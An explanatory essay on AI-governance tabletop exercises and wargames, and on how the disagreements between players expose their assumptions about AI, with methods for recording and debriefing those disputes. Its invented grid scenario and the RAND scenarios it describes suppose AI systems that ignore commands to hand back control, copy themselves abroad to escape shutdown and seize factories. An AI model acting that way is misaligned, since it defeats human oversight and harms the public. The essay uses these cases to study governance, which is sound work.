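# What disagreements between players in tabletop exercises reveal about AI governance assumptions

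## What is a policy tabletop exercise, and what counts as a disagreement in one?

A policy tabletop exercise is a facilitated discussion in which officials and experts respond to an invented crisis, usually in assigned roles and over several turns. The participants hear what has happened, debate it, and recommend what a government, company or other body should do. RAND, a US nonprofit research organisation, was running such exercises on nuclear weapons in the early 1990s. In the 2020s, RAND and several other institutes applied them to artificial intelligence.

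In an invented example of a tabletop exercise, an AI system that balances a country's electricity grid cuts off two regions for forty minutes, then ignores a command to hand control back to human operators. This story, along with any news reports and intelligence briefings the organisers add, is the scenario. The players discuss it for an hour, and then the organisers move the story forward three days, by which time engineers have found copies of the system on servers in a neighbouring country. Each stretch of story, with the discussion that follows it, is a turn. Each player has a role, such as energy minister, defence minister or chief executive of the company that built the system, which gives them interests to look after.

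The facilitator runs the discussion and draws out responses. If players can act as well as talk, an adjudicator decides whether their actions succeed. For example, if the defence minister sends engineers to cut the power to those servers, the adjudicator decides whether they get there in time. The adjudicator may be a person, a group or an AI. After play, participants explain and review what they did in a structured discussion called the debriefing. The organisers later write an after-action report, usually the only part outsiders see, which gives their account of what happened and what they conclude from it.

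### Who decides what happens next

Organisers use the terms "tabletop exercise" and "wargame" loosely. RAND's *A Wargame Method for Assessing Risk and Resilience of Military Command-and-Control Organizations*, for example, is a guide to running a tabletop exercise, which it calls a wargaming method. Asking who decides what happens next in a game is more useful than going by its name.

In a discussion exercise, the organisers decide in advance what will happen. The copies of the grid system, for example, turn up abroad in the second turn whatever the players recommended in the first. The players all face the same problem and have no opponent. *AI National Security Scenarios*, from the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), draws on one such exercise, a full-day session on AI and national security that CIGI held with Canada's Privy Council Office in spring 2025.

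In a matrix game, the players help decide whether an action succeeds. One player proposes an action and gives reasons why it should work, and the others give reasons why it should fail. A judgement, a vote or a roll of the dice then decides the outcome. In the grid case, the defence minister might argue that engineers can reach the servers within an hour, and the science adviser might answer that the system will have moved by then. If the group puts the odds at two in three, they can roll a die to decide the result. An argument about how an AI behaves therefore directly affects what happens in the game.

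Longer wargames usually set teams with competing aims against one another, and an adjudicator decides the results of their moves. *Flagship Games*, from the MIT Wargaming Lab, describes the lab's 2025 game, Crisis 2030, in which 30 people played for two days in four teams: the US government, European governments, the Russian government, and private companies from both sides of the Atlantic. Shorter team games can work the same way. *BEYOND HUMAN CONTROL*, a TIME magazine story, follows twelve former officials, academics and AI researchers through a simulated race between the United States and China. The American team chose to block all chip exports to China, but it was the moderator who decided that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan.

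Facilitators of Intelligence Rising, an exercise about possible AI futures, oversaw 43 games in four years, and Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) drew on their experience. Organisers have begun to assign some roles to AI. In the exercise that CSIS's *Red Kraken* recounts, members of two US House committees played Washington and a custom-built AI agent played Beijing. An AI can also adjudicate, and Matlin (2026) warns in *Position* that in such a game a language model's wording can determine both what a player attempts and what then happens in the simulation.

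### The Day After format

Several of the AI exercises use a RAND format called "The Day After". Millot, Molander and Wilson (1993), in *“The Day After...” Study*, applied it to nuclear proliferation. RAND later used it for attacks on computer networks. Molander, Riddile and Wilson (1996), in *Strategic Information Warfare*, report six runs between January and June 1995, all about a US and allied conflict with Iran. The organisers revised the scenario as they went.

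*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the AI version in detail. Between 10 and 16 people meet for two hours, with no preparation. In the runs it describes, the players form the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, a group of senior officials who advise the US president, and the facilitator plays the National Security Advisor who has called the meeting. A player might represent the Treasury's interests, for example, but doesn't have to imitate any real Treasury secretary. The crisis is set 12 to 18 months in the future, and players assume that technology and politics are roughly as they are today unless the organisers specify otherwise.

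In the first turn, an expert briefs the group and takes clarifying questions. The Robot Insurgency briefing describes a cyberattack on driverless vehicles, drones, robots and the controls of water and power systems. The attack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who launched it. The facilitator then leads the group through its objectives, the courses of action its fictional staff have prepared, and the possible consequences of each.

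The second turn is set a week later. The group learns from a new briefing that AI agents carried out the attack on their own, have spread through computer systems worldwide, and have started taking over factories for no known reason. The group then advises the president again. RAND's researchers write both turns beforehand, so the players' advice in the first turn could not have prevented the events of the second.

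At the end, the facilitator asks the players to judge their first answers. The people and roles are the same but the facts have changed, so a player who regrets their earlier advice can often name the belief that changed. In some runs, the group also works backwards from the crisis to find steps that might have prevented or softened it.

The players vary a good deal from one run to the next. In the third of the four Robot Insurgency runs, nine of the twelve players were junior analysts. In the fourth, three current or former US government principals (top officials) and eight other current or former government staff played the same committee.

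RAND's European colleagues adapted the format for exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, described in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). In each exercise, 15 to 20 senior officials played a cabinet. In the first turn, criminals use FlowGPT, a fictional AI model with government backing, to carry out cyberattacks, and the government can at least put pressure on the developer. The second turn introduces an equally capable rival that anyone can download and run, so the government no longer has that leverage.

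RAND calls its main AI series Infinite Potential, or the Day After AGI exercises. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. Smith and colleagues mention other definitions based on how fast a system could pass human level, and players argue about the definition too.

The series has grown quickly. In October 2025 Girven, who works on it at RAND, counted 52 runs across nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours over the previous year. That comes to 13 or 14 people per two-hour run. RAND puts the total number of runs in the hundreds on an undated page, *“Day After” AGI Games*.

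The published accounts cover far fewer:

- Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, report six runs. China announces a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within a year, and then an American company claims to have got there and asks for government support. This was the first after-action report in the series, in October 2025.
- Smith and colleagues cover the four Robot Insurgency runs, played over two months from the spring of 2025.
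- Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, report ten runs with 119 participants, on a pandemic that starts with the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. They published in April 2026.
- Sytsma and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios*, bring together 26 games played between April 2025 and May 2026. Their report came out in November 2026.

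The three European sessions bring the total to 49 runs. *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026) also uses observations from five RAND-designed exercises on what business and civil society can do about AI risks. Some of those five may be among the 26.

### What counts as a dispute

A dispute is an expressed disagreement between participants about what is true, what will happen, what matters or what to do. A player who privately thinks the scenario is nonsense has not disputed anything. Shared uncertainty is not a dispute either. If every minister in the grid case wonders whether engineers can find all the copies, a dispute begins only when one says they can and another says they can't. Two groups that play the same scenario on different days and give opposite advice differ in outcome, which is how a game ends or what a group decides, but they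 have not had a dispute because they never responded to each other.

After-action reports do not always distinguish disagreements from questions the players shared. Smith and colleagues list seven "key issues" on which the players' advice depended, and add that the need to settle them often appeared as "tension or disagreement". They do not report how many players took each side. Some of the seven may have divided the players, while others may have been questions that everyone wanted answered.

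Disputes also differ in subject. Staff at RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* say people often disagree about the timelines, capabilities and risks of advanced AI. Players in the role of ministers argue about other things too. The seven kinds of dispute below are inferred from how the exercises work. RAND's analysts sort their notes differently, into key issues, capabilities that players wished they had, and playbooks, which are response plans prepared before a crisis. Every example comes from the invented grid scenario.

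| What the dispute is about | Invented example | What it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| What has happened | The intelligence chief blames a foreign service for the blackout; the energy minister thinks the system caused it unaided. | AI, if one side's account requires an AI with a particular ability |
| How the AI will behave | The science adviser expects more power cuts if operators try to take over; the energy minister expects the system to go on balancing the grid. | AI, directly |
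| Whether people can control it | The defence minister thinks engineers can switch off every copy by morning; the chief executive thinks they need a month. | AI, directly |
| What it or its makers intend | The science adviser thinks the system copied itself abroad to escape a shutdown; the chief executive puts the copies down to a routine backup. | AI directly, or the people behind it |
| What matters most | The health minister wants power for hospitals tonight, even from this system; the defence minister would accept a week of blackouts to be rid of it. | Values |
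| Whose institution should act | The energy minister claims the decision to disconnect the system; the defence minister claims it as a security matter. | Roles |
| Whether a ruling is plausible | The adjudicator rules that the system reached a thousand more servers overnight; the chief executive objects that it could not have found the computing power. | Rules of the game, and sometimes AI |

An assumption is a belief that a recommendation depends on, stated or not. Disputes about an AI's behaviour, control and aims most directly reveal assumptions about AI. Controllability means whether people can restrict, correct or shut down an AI system in time and without unacceptable consequences. Two players can therefore agree that an off switch exists but disagree about controllability, if one of them thinks using it would black out the country. Players can also agree about what an AI will do but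 disagree about why. Both ministers may expect another power cut tomorrow, while one attributes it to a bug and the other to a misaligned AI, meaning a system that pursues goals its developers or users did not want.

A dispute about what has happened is harder to classify. In the first turn of Robot Insurgency, players had to decide whether the likely attacker was China, terrorists or a rogue AI. Anyone who took the rogue AI seriously had to believe that an AI could carry out such an attack alone, but an argument over whether China or terrorists were responsible need not involve any belief about AI.

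Disputes about values and institutions can arise in any crisis. In the 1995 exercises, which did not involve AI, participants disagreed over whether to mix domestic law enforcement with foreign intelligence. Disagreements about facts and values can also occur in the same exercise. According to Predd and colleagues, the Two Moonshots players debated what China could do to the United States if it reached AGI first, a question of fact, and also disagreed over how much weight to give that danger relative to threats to humanity as a whole.

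Some objections to a ruling are only complaints about the game, but others rest on assumptions about AI. The chief executive in the table, for example, rejects the ruling because of a belief about how much computing power the system needs. The Day After format has no rulings, so a player with the same doubt has to direct it at the scenario. Molander and colleagues considered such doubts relevant, and they wanted senior participants' views on the plausibility of their scenario, among other matters.

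One exchange can fit several rows of the table. When the defence minister wants to shut down the grid system tonight and the health minister refuses, they may disagree about how to weigh hospitals against security or about whether the shutdown would work. A facilitator can find out by asking the health minister whether they would still object if the shutdown were certain to succeed. If so, the two ministers disagree about what matters; otherwise, their dispute is about control.

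## Why study the disputes and not the outcome?

Suppose two groups play the grid scenario and both advise the head of government to shut the system down. Players in one group think the system is dangerous and easy to switch off. In the other, most players doubt that a shutdown would work but are frightened enough to try it. A government that saw only the advice might conclude that both groups expected a shutdown to work.

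The argument for studying players' reasons is older than games about AI. Three people have made versions of it: Edward Parson, who studied environmental policy at Harvard; Elizabeth Bartels, who designs games at RAND; and Stephen Downes-Martin, who has written about how military wargames go wrong.

### Games as a way to find out what people think

RAND's Robot Insurgency report cites Parson's 1996 chapter "What Can You Learn from a Game?" for the idea that games help when nobody yet knows which factors in a policy problem matter or how they are related. Parson considered four uses for games: running experiments, teaching decision-makers, prompting new ideas, and combining knowledge from different fields. According to *Parson: What Can you Learn from a Game?* (2007), a blog post that summarises and quotes the chapter, he thought games unsuitable for most experiments because organisers can't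 repeat a complex game under controlled conditions. He was also wary of using games to teach, because that assumes the designers already understand the problem. He thought games had so far been most valuable for prompting ideas.

In that kind of game, players can challenge the lessons, and the design that led to them, as the designers' equals. If a player in the grid game objected that no AI could copy itself abroad in three days, an experimenter would see the player as an uncooperative subject, but Parson would see the objection as part of the game's purpose.

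In the working paper *How Should We Study Global Environmental Problems?*, Parson (1996) describes players as both inquirers and objects of study. The organisers can watch what players do and then question them about it: "If something happens, you can ask why". Players can explain what made an idea persuasive and what would weaken it. Parson adds that players who alternate between opposing and cooperative roles can uncover the presumptions behind their disagreement, the evidence that would change their minds, and policies that would work whichever side is right.

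Other ways of consulting experts tend to remove disagreement. In the Delphi method, organisers poll experts several times and show them one another's anonymous answers between rounds. The answers usually converge, but Parson warns that this may partly reflect pressure to conform. Panels that write official reports need consensus, so they may weaken a statement until nobody objects.

The value of a game can have little to do with how it ends, as one of Parson's examples shows. In 1964, the economist Thomas Schelling described a crisis exercise about a Soviet invasion of northern Iran in which a military planner realised that Tehran had ten times as much jet fuel as anyone had thought, because people there cooked with kerosene, which aircraft could also use. Schwabe (1994) took a similar view at RAND in *An Introduction to Analytic Gaming*, writing that games do not solve problems but good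 ones increase understanding.

Bartels's contribution was to separate games by what their organisers want to learn. In 2020 she described four types of game that can inform policy, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues summarise. The examples here are invented:

- **System exploration** games draw out experts' mental models, meaning their working pictures of how a problem behaves and how it may develop. Engineers and ministers might talk through how the grid system would react to a shutdown order.
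- **Alternative conditions** games compare decisions made in different circumstances. Half the groups might have a tested off switch, and half might not.
- **Innovation** games look for options that break with the status quo, such as a way to isolate the system without a blackout.
- **Evaluation** games judge players' actions against a standard, such as the government's emergency plan.

Disputes are most useful in system exploration, where two engineers who disagree about how the system would react give the organisers two mental models to compare. In an alternative conditions game, by contrast, the organisers need to know what each group decided. Smith and colleagues do not use Bartels's labels in their account of Robot Insurgency, but their stated aim of learning how a problem is structured and which factors matter is closest to system exploration. Their search for missing capabilities and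 response plans also resembles an innovation game.

In *Adjudication*, Downes-Martin (2013) wrote about games on novel problems, such as information warfare or a regional nuclear conflict, where there is little experience or data to draw on. He gave two main reasons why such games produce unreliable results. Organisers assume that adjudicators are impartial when they are dominant players, and they make the players' decisions the game's primary output. According to Epstein's (2026) summary of the article in *Thumb on the scale*, the output worth keeping is the reasoning behind the decisions.

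Downes-Martin's point applies strongly to AI. When naval officers practise a familiar manoeuvre, an instructor can compare their decisions with what has worked before. No government has had to deal with AI agents that spread worldwide and take over factories, so an analyst of Robot Insurgency has no record to compare the players' decisions with. The analyst can still ask whether the players' reasons are consistent and what evidence would support them.

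### Why one ending is weak evidence

The organisers of a Day After exercise write both turns beforehand, so the only outcome the players control is their advice. It is hard to generalise from a single group's advice.

One reason outcomes are hard to generalise from is the small number of runs. Suppose three of four groups recommend a shutdown. Even if the groups were independent and drawn at random from all the officials who might face the decision, a standard 95% confidence interval for the share of such groups that would recommend it runs from about 19% to 99%. Real groups are not random samples, so the true uncertainty is greater. Parson describes games as small samples of rich, complex events and thinks much of what happens in them won't generalise. He also warns that taking part is so vivid that people become too confident in the lessons.

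Designers also affect the outcome because they choose the players, decide what counts as relevant, and may drop hints without meaning to. In an extreme case that Parson cites, the Japanese navy's rigged war games before the battle of Midway misled senior decision-makers into authorising the attack. Honest designers also change their exercises as they learn. Smith and colleagues made small changes to the scenario and the suggested courses of action between their four runs, so even those were not exact repeats.

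It can also be hard to tell what caused an outcome. Parson calls the outcomes of games vastly over-determined, meaning that several causes might each have been enough to produce them. A group in the grid game might decide to wait because the chair is cautious, because the briefing makes the shutdown sound difficult, or because the two hours are nearly up. An observer who sees only the decision could choose any of these explanations.

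Chance also affects the outcome. At the two-in-three odds in the grid example, the engineers will fail to reach the servers in one game out of three, even with the same players and the same arguments. Early luck affects the rest of the game too. Rubel (2006), in *The Epistemology of War Gaming*, quotes the wargame specialist Peter Perla's definition of a war game, in which events affect the players' decisions and those decisions affect events.

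Epstein measured how much a game's results can depend on the adjudicator. He took 378 player actions from nine games of an AI-refereed exercise and had other adjudicators rule on them again with the same dice rolls. A panel of four AI judges reversed 40 of the results, though the total number of successes rose by only eight. One of the exercise's four published findings was based on just 15 rulings, and how often it appeared changed under most of the AI adjudicators.

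Chance affects the players' arguments less than it affects the outcome. When the defence minister and the science adviser argue over whether engineers can reach the servers in time, they reveal the same two assumptions whatever the die shows. The briefing and the assigned roles can still influence what they argue about.

A single outcome can at least show that something is possible. In 1990 a health authority in England ran a simulation of the planned internal market in the National Health Service, in which some bodies would buy care and others would provide it. The buyers were short of money and pressed hospitals to lower the quality of care. This one game showed that the health service needed to agree on measures of quality beforehand. It could not show how often buyers would behave that way, and it was useful only because the organisers could see why the buyers had done so.

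### What many games can add

The main objection is that organisers can simply play more games. The Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University building an open archive of wargames, supports both sides of the argument. It says the primary value of wargames is in understanding the choices that lead to outcomes, but it also wants analysts to do more to find patterns of outcomes and behaviour across games.

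Repeating an exercise reduces the effect of luck and of unusual players. If 30 of 40 groups recommended a shutdown, the confidence interval would narrow to about 59% to 87%. Smith and colleagues say that once RAND has run a scenario enough times, researchers will look for trends and make judgements about the best policies.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues identified 12 recurring patterns across 43 games of Intelligence Rising. Teams often reached the most advanced level of AI at the same time, and the losing side in a race often used military action to stop the winner from deploying it. The facilitators also list the theft of AI models, or of the methods behind them, among the most common events. Because the games involved so many different players, one person's preference for espionage can't explain how often theft occurred.

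Running more games does not remove an influence that is present in all of them. If the rules make theft easy and useful, players will steal in the last game for the same reason as in the first. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report the experiences of three facilitators who also helped design the game and write the paper. These facilitators acknowledge "both explicitly and implicitly pushing narratives in particular directions". They had completed record forms for only 17 of the 43 games, and they recruited groups largely by word of mouth, often among people already interested in AI risk.

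Patterns are more informative when organisers change one condition and keep the rest the same, as in Bartels's alternative conditions games. If groups with a tested off switch recommend shutdown far more often than groups without one, the switch probably matters. The organisers would still need to hear the players' reasons to know whether the switch made them more confident that a shutdown would work or less worried about its consequences.

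### A worked example: whether to shut down an AI

A simple model shows how much a recommendation can conceal. Let p be the chance that an AI will cause a loss, L, if people leave it running. The expected loss from leaving it on is then p × L. A shutdown costs C whether or not it succeeds, and it succeeds with probability q. If it fails, the AI may still cause the loss, so the expected total from trying is C + p × (1 − q) × L. Trying is better when that total is less than p × L, which simplifies to:

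**p × q × L > C**

Five invented players agree that the loss would be 100, in whatever units they use to measure harm, but they differ on the rest.

| Player | Chance AI causes the loss (p) | Chance shutdown works (q) | Cost of shutdown (C) | p × q × L | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.8 | 20 | 32 | Shut down |
| B | 0.1 | 0.8 | 20 | 8 | Wait |
| C | 0.4 | 0.3 | 20 | 12 | Wait |
| D | 0.4 | 0.8 | 40 | 32 | Wait |
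| E | 0.9 | 0.3 | 20 | 27 | Shut down |

Players B, C and D all want to wait, but for different reasons. B doubts that the AI will do any harm. C is as worried as A but doubts that the shutdown will work. D agrees with A about the AI and the off switch but thinks a shutdown would cost twice as much. To change their advice, B would need enough evidence of danger to raise p above 0.25, C would need an off switch that works more than half the time, and D would need the cost to fall below 32, perhaps because hospitals had better generators. If an after-action report recorded only that three players voted to wait, a government would not know which of these to work on.

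Players A and E give the same advice but agree on little else. A thinks the AI is moderately dangerous and has a good off switch, while E is almost sure of disaster and expects the shutdown to fail. They have no reason to argue in the game, and a note-taker may record a consensus. Suppose engineers then report that the off switch has only a 0.3 chance of working. A's figure falls to 12 and A now wants to wait, but E's advice doesn't change because E already expected the shutdown to fail.

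If the five players voted, waiting would win three to two. Yet four of them put the chance of the loss at 0.4 or higher, three think the shutdown has a 0.8 chance of working, and four put its cost at 20. Anyone who accepted the majority view on each question would recommend a shutdown. Social choice theorists call this the discursive dilemma, in which a group can vote for a conclusion that conflicts with its majority views on the questions behind it.

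The facilitator can separate the three players who want to wait by asking them two questions. The first, as with the health minister earlier, is whether they would shut the system down if they were certain the shutdown would work. C would, since the expected benefit rises to 40 against a cost of 20. B still wouldn't (10 against 20), and D would see no net gain (40 against 40). The second question is whether they would shut it down at half the cost. D now would (32 against 20), but B still wouldn't (8 against 10). A facilitator who asked only the first question could easily mistake B's doubt about the danger for a difference in values.

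D's higher figure for the blackout could reflect either a belief or a value. D may expect a longer blackout than the others, or may expect the same blackout and care more about the hospital patients. The facilitator can ask everyone how many hospitals would lose power and for how long. If D's forecast matches A's, they probably differ in values. The size of the loss raises the same problem. A player who agreed with A about everything else but put the loss at 50 would get 16 and choose to wait, just as D does.

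The model assumes that a failed shutdown leaves the danger unchanged, whereas the science adviser in the grid game expects more power cuts if operators try to take over. Suppose player C believed that a failed attempt would raise the chance of the loss from 0.4 to 0.6. The expected loss after trying would be 0.7 × 0.6 × 100, or 42, compared with 40 if operators left the system alone. C would then oppose the shutdown even if it caused no other loss. The model also leaves out the option of waiting a day to learn more, and it treats a small chance of a huge loss the same as a large chance of a small one when the expected losses are equal, though many ministers would not.

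Real players seldom give numbers, but they raise the same considerations. Smith and colleagues report that players in all four Robot Insurgency runs questioned whether the United States could carry out a wide-scale shutdown, which is a doubt about q. Players also worried about the social and economic side effects of emergency measures, and so about C. In the second turn they had to judge the goals of an AI that would not communicate with them, which affects p. Smith and colleagues list all three concerns among their seven key issues, but the link to the model is an inference.

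### What a dispute can establish

When players A and C argue about the off switch, their dispute may show that two informed people hold incompatible assumptions and that the difference matters to the choice, but each part of that needs checking. How much the players know about the subject depends on whom the organisers invited. They may also mean different things by the same words. If A is talking about switching off one data centre and C about finding every copy of the system, both could be right.

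A disagreement can also be real without changing what a player recommends. A player who put the chance of the loss at 0.2 could argue for the whole two hours with B, who puts it at 0.1. But if that player shared B's other beliefs, they would get 16 and still want to wait. To find out whether a disagreement matters, the facilitator can ask each player what they would recommend if the other were right.

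The dispute between A and C doesn't show which of them is right about the off switch. Counting the players on each side wouldn't settle it either. Parson notes that analysts who combine experts' estimates often assume a view is more likely to be true the more experts hold it, and he calls this assumption controversial. A dispute also doesn't show how common each view is, because the organisers choose the players, some players talk much more than others, and one confident sceptic can start an argument that takes up half the session. To learn what officials in general believe, researchers would need to survey a representative sample of them.

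Disputes help in deciding what to investigate next. Bartels (2017), in *Adding Shots on Target*, an article for the national security site War on the Rocks, recommends combining games with modelling and exercises because each produces different evidence. She points out that a game can't credibly predict how well a new weapon will perform. It can't credibly predict how well an off switch will work either. Engineers could test A's and C's estimates by trying to shut down a copy of the system on an isolated network, and economists could estimate the cost of a blackout. If D accepted all their results and still wanted to wait, the remaining disagreement would be about how much harm to hospital patients is acceptable, which ministers would have to decide for themselves.

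## How are disputes recorded and debriefed?

An analyst can compare players' assumptions only if somebody wrote them down. RAND's researchers explain in the Robot Insurgency report how they do this.

### From the discussion to the after-action report

Smith and colleagues describe a procedure with four steps:

1. In each run, a dedicated notetaker records the discussion, listening for the issues that players are struggling with and for the capabilities and response plans they want. Players state some of these outright, and the notetaker infers others from what they say.
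2. RAND analysts who watched the run go back over the notes. They pick out the key issues on which the players' advice depended.
3. The researchers compare notes from all the runs of a scenario and write an after-action report.
4. They treat each key issue as a gap in what the government knows. If players needed an answer before they could give advice, someone should look for that answer before a real crisis.

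Players often argued over these issues, but the report usually presents them as questions, such as which infrastructure to unplug first, so readers can't see who took which side.

The clearest exception is an argument about civilians. In two of the four runs, players discussed what the government should tell the public. Some thought the threat might call for a kind of civil defence, in which ordinary people could even destroy potentially dangerous robots and other machines. Others replied that vigilantes could wreck equipment the country needed and make the damage worse. Neither group settled the matter, though both agreed that the government would need effective messaging whatever it decided. Smith and colleagues report this argument under response plans, but they mention no disagreement in their key issue on the public's reaction.

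This passage gives both positions and a reason for each, but not how many players held them. Between 23 and 27 people took part in the two runs, depending on which two they were. The wording could describe an even split, or two or three people disagreeing with everyone else. Smith and colleagues do report whether a subject came up in one run, two or all four, but one persistent player can be enough to put a subject on the list for a whole run.

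Readers also don't learn who was speaking. The players in one run were all current or former government officials, while most of those in another were junior analysts, so it would help to know whether the supporters of civil defence had ever managed an emergency. It would also help to know whether they were the ones who doubted that the AI could be shut down. If so, the argument about civilians may have depended on an assumption about whether the AI could be controlled; otherwise, it may have been mainly about public order.

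Without a transcript, nobody outside the project can check the notetaker's interpretation. A player who says "we can't just pull the plug" might mean that the off switch won't work, that hospitals would lose power, or that the president lacks the legal authority. The notetaker has a few seconds to choose among these, and analysts who rely on the notes may never learn of the other possible meanings.

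There are good reasons not to publish everything. Officials may speak more freely if they know that nobody will quote them by name. But organisers could report numbers, roles and reasons without names. An entry for the invented grid game might read:

> *Can engineers switch off every copy by morning?* The defence and energy ministers said yes, because each copy needs a large data centre and few exist. The chief executive and the science adviser said no, because the system could run more slowly on smaller machines. The health minister was undecided. The energy minister changed sides after the second briefing.

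This entry shows that the argument is really about how much computing power the system needs, a question engineers could investigate. Keeping such records takes effort, and the facilitators of Intelligence Rising completed their forms for fewer than half of the games.

### Recording each player's estimate

Every contested action in a matrix game needs a ruling, which gives organisers a natural point to record the dispute. By then the players have already listed reasons for and against the action. Tom Mouat, a British Army major who has run these games since 1988, sets out several ways to reach the ruling in *Practical Advice on Matrix Games* (2020). An umpire can decide, but then only the umpire's judgement goes on record. The group can talk until it agrees, but even professionals may take a long time and still fail.

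For policy and analytical games, Mouat recommends a method he calls estimative probability. After the players hear the arguments, everyone in the room, including people with no role in the game, chooses a card showing the odds of success. They choose without discussion and reveal their cards at the same time. The facilitator combines the cards into a single figure and rolls dice against it. Anyone whose estimate is far from the rest can then briefly explain it.

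In 2020 Mouat preferred to combine the cards using the mode (the most common estimate) or the median (the middle one), because both are quicker to find than the mean. According to Epstein's summary of a 2023 version of the guide, Mouat now uses the median for groups of fewer than about twenty, to limit the effect of extreme estimates. He also tells organisers to record the spread, because disagreement is a finding in an analytical game.

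For example, if the defence minister plans to cut the power to the servers abroad, the players must estimate the chance that engineers will cut it before the system moves elsewhere. They give their reasons only after the reveal.

| Player | Estimate | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Defence minister | 90% | The engineers are an hour away, and the system has no reason to move. |
| Energy minister | 70% | The engineers will get there, but may need time to find the right cables. |
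| Health minister | 70% | The defence minister seems to know how far away the engineers are. |
| Chief executive | 30% | The neighbouring country's police may not let the engineers in. |
| Science adviser | 10% | The system will notice the attempt and copy itself somewhere else. |

The estimates, in order, are 10, 30, 70, 70 and 90, so the median is 70. The facilitator rolls percentage dice, and the engineers succeed on 70 or less. The mean is 54. If the science adviser had said 50 instead of 10, the mean would have risen to 62 but the median would have stayed at 70.

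That stability is useful for running a game, but it hides disagreement from anyone studying players' assumptions. Only the science adviser expects the AI to resist, and the size of that player's doubt has no effect on the odds. If all five players had said 70, the dice roll would have been the same. An analyst can see the disagreement only in the spread, which is 80 points here and would have been zero in that case.

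An analyst cannot tell from the spread what the disagreement is about, because players can give similar estimates for different reasons. The chief executive and the science adviser both gave low estimates, but the chief executive was worried about foreign police and had not said anything about the AI. Two ministers said 70, also for different reasons, and the health minister was mostly trusting a colleague. An analyst also should not treat a wide spread as a warning that a ruling is fragile, since it did not indicate fragility when Epstein tested a panel of AI judges.

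The wording of the action also affects which disputes arise. If the plan had been only for engineers to reach the building, the science adviser might have said 90, and the dispute about the AI would not have come up. Mouat asks players to state an action with a measurable result, which helps the facilitator see what each estimate refers to.

Mouat has players choose alone because of research on crowds. Groups tend to estimate well when their members know different things and judge independently, and worse when people copy one another or defer to a senior figure. When players vote by a show of hands, he wants the most senior people to vote last. Estimative probability only partly protects independence, because players choose after hearing the arguments, and a confident opening speech can still influence every player's choice of card.

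Players may also choose the card that helps them win. Mouat tells them to step back from their roles when they estimate, but accepts that this is hard for people who are competitive or absorbed in the story. He suggests organisers may have to stop players from voting on their own actions. In the example, leaving out the defence minister's estimate would leave 10, 30, 70 and 70, and the median would fall from 70 to 50, halfway between the middle two.

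### What a "not sure" vote means

Some groups refuse to roll dice, especially when senior officials think it makes the exercise look like a children's game. For them, Mouat offers a vote in which players should choose "agree" or "disagree" only if they are certain, and otherwise "I'm not sure". He credits Sue Collins of NATO's Allied Command Transformation for her work on these methods.

Suppose twelve people vote on whether the public will accept a week-long shutdown of the grid system. In one game, three agree, two disagree and seven are not sure. In another, six agree, five disagree and one is not sure. The motion passes by one vote each time, but Mouat would interpret the first result as a sign that the decision probably has little effect and few people care about it. He would interpret the second as a sign that the decision is divisive and could provoke a backlash that other players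 exploit in later turns. He adds that the reasons for such disagreements can be very illuminating.

The vote partly separates a dispute from shared uncertainty. But Mouat lets "not sure" cover indifference and irrelevance as well as doubt, and questions about AI need to distinguish these. Seven players who answer "not sure" about how the grid system would react to a shutdown need evidence about the system if they don't know, but nothing if they don't care. Separate cards for "I don't know" and "it doesn't matter" would solve this, though that is an inference and not part of Mouat's method.

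The estimative cards have no "not sure" option. Epstein reports that they run from 10 to 90 per cent, so a player with no idea has to choose a number and may well settle on 50. Another player might choose 50 after weighing strong evidence on both sides, so the facilitator would have to ask players why they chose it.

Players in matrix games often negotiate privately between turns, so some disagreements never reach a vote. Mouat wants organisers of analytical games to record what the players proposed, whether they agreed and why. If talks fail, he wants them to record both the public and the private reasons. For example, the chief executive might tell the cabinet that a shutdown is technically impossible but privately tell the energy minister that it would ruin the company. An analyst who had only the public reason would record a belief about controllability that the chief executive may not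 hold.

Adjudicators also make assumptions. Epstein describes a failing that a 2004 report from CNA, a US research organisation, calls the hand wave. Adjudicators lose track of their assumptions, and events start to break the game's own rules. The remedy is to write down the major assumptions behind each assessment. In the grid game, an adjudicator who rules that the system escaped in ten minutes should record how fast they assumed it can copy itself, so that players can challenge the figure and adjudicators can reuse it in later rulings.

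### What research on debriefing supports

Players give some of their reasons during play, and a facilitator can ask for the rest in the debriefing. David Crookall, a specialist in simulation and gaming, has argued for years that debriefing deserves more attention. *Serious Games, Debriefing, and Simulation/Gaming as a Discipline* (Crookall, 2010) calls it vital both for learning and for establishing the field as a discipline. *Learning from geoscience games through debriefing* (Crookall and Promduangsri, 2018) claims that players do their significant learning in the debriefing, which is usually the most important part of a session. Even so, organisers often overlook it, according to *How to debrief geo-simulation/games* (Crookall, 2024). These sources are an editorial, a conference abstract and a conference poster, so their claims rest on long experience rather than a controlled comparison.

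Facilitators have many models to choose from. eCampusOntario's *Debriefing Model Examples* (2022) lists several, including one that the communication scholar Linda Lederman published in 1992. Her model has three stages:

- **Systematic reflection and analysis.** Players go over what happened. In the grid game, they might establish who recommended what when the copies turned up abroad.
- **Intensification and personalization.** Players turn to their own part in it. The defence minister might explain why it seemed so certain that the engineers would arrive in time.
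- **Generalization and application.** Players consider what applies outside the game, such as what a real government should do about its grid.

For someone studying disputes, the middle stage is probably the most valuable, because each player gives a personal reason before the group looks for a common lesson. If the facilitator hurries to the last stage, the group may list lessons that everyone can accept, such as "we need better communication", and leave out the disagreement.

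Other debriefing models are less suited to the purpose. In Plus-Delta, for example, the facilitator asks what went well and what the learner would like to change. The science adviser could answer that the cabinet should have acted sooner without mentioning the belief that the system would escape.

Research also doesn't show which debriefing model works best. *A Review of Debriefing Practices* covers ten earlier reviews from several professions, including three meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. It found little consensus on effective practice, partly because researchers used different methods and terms and studied different professions.

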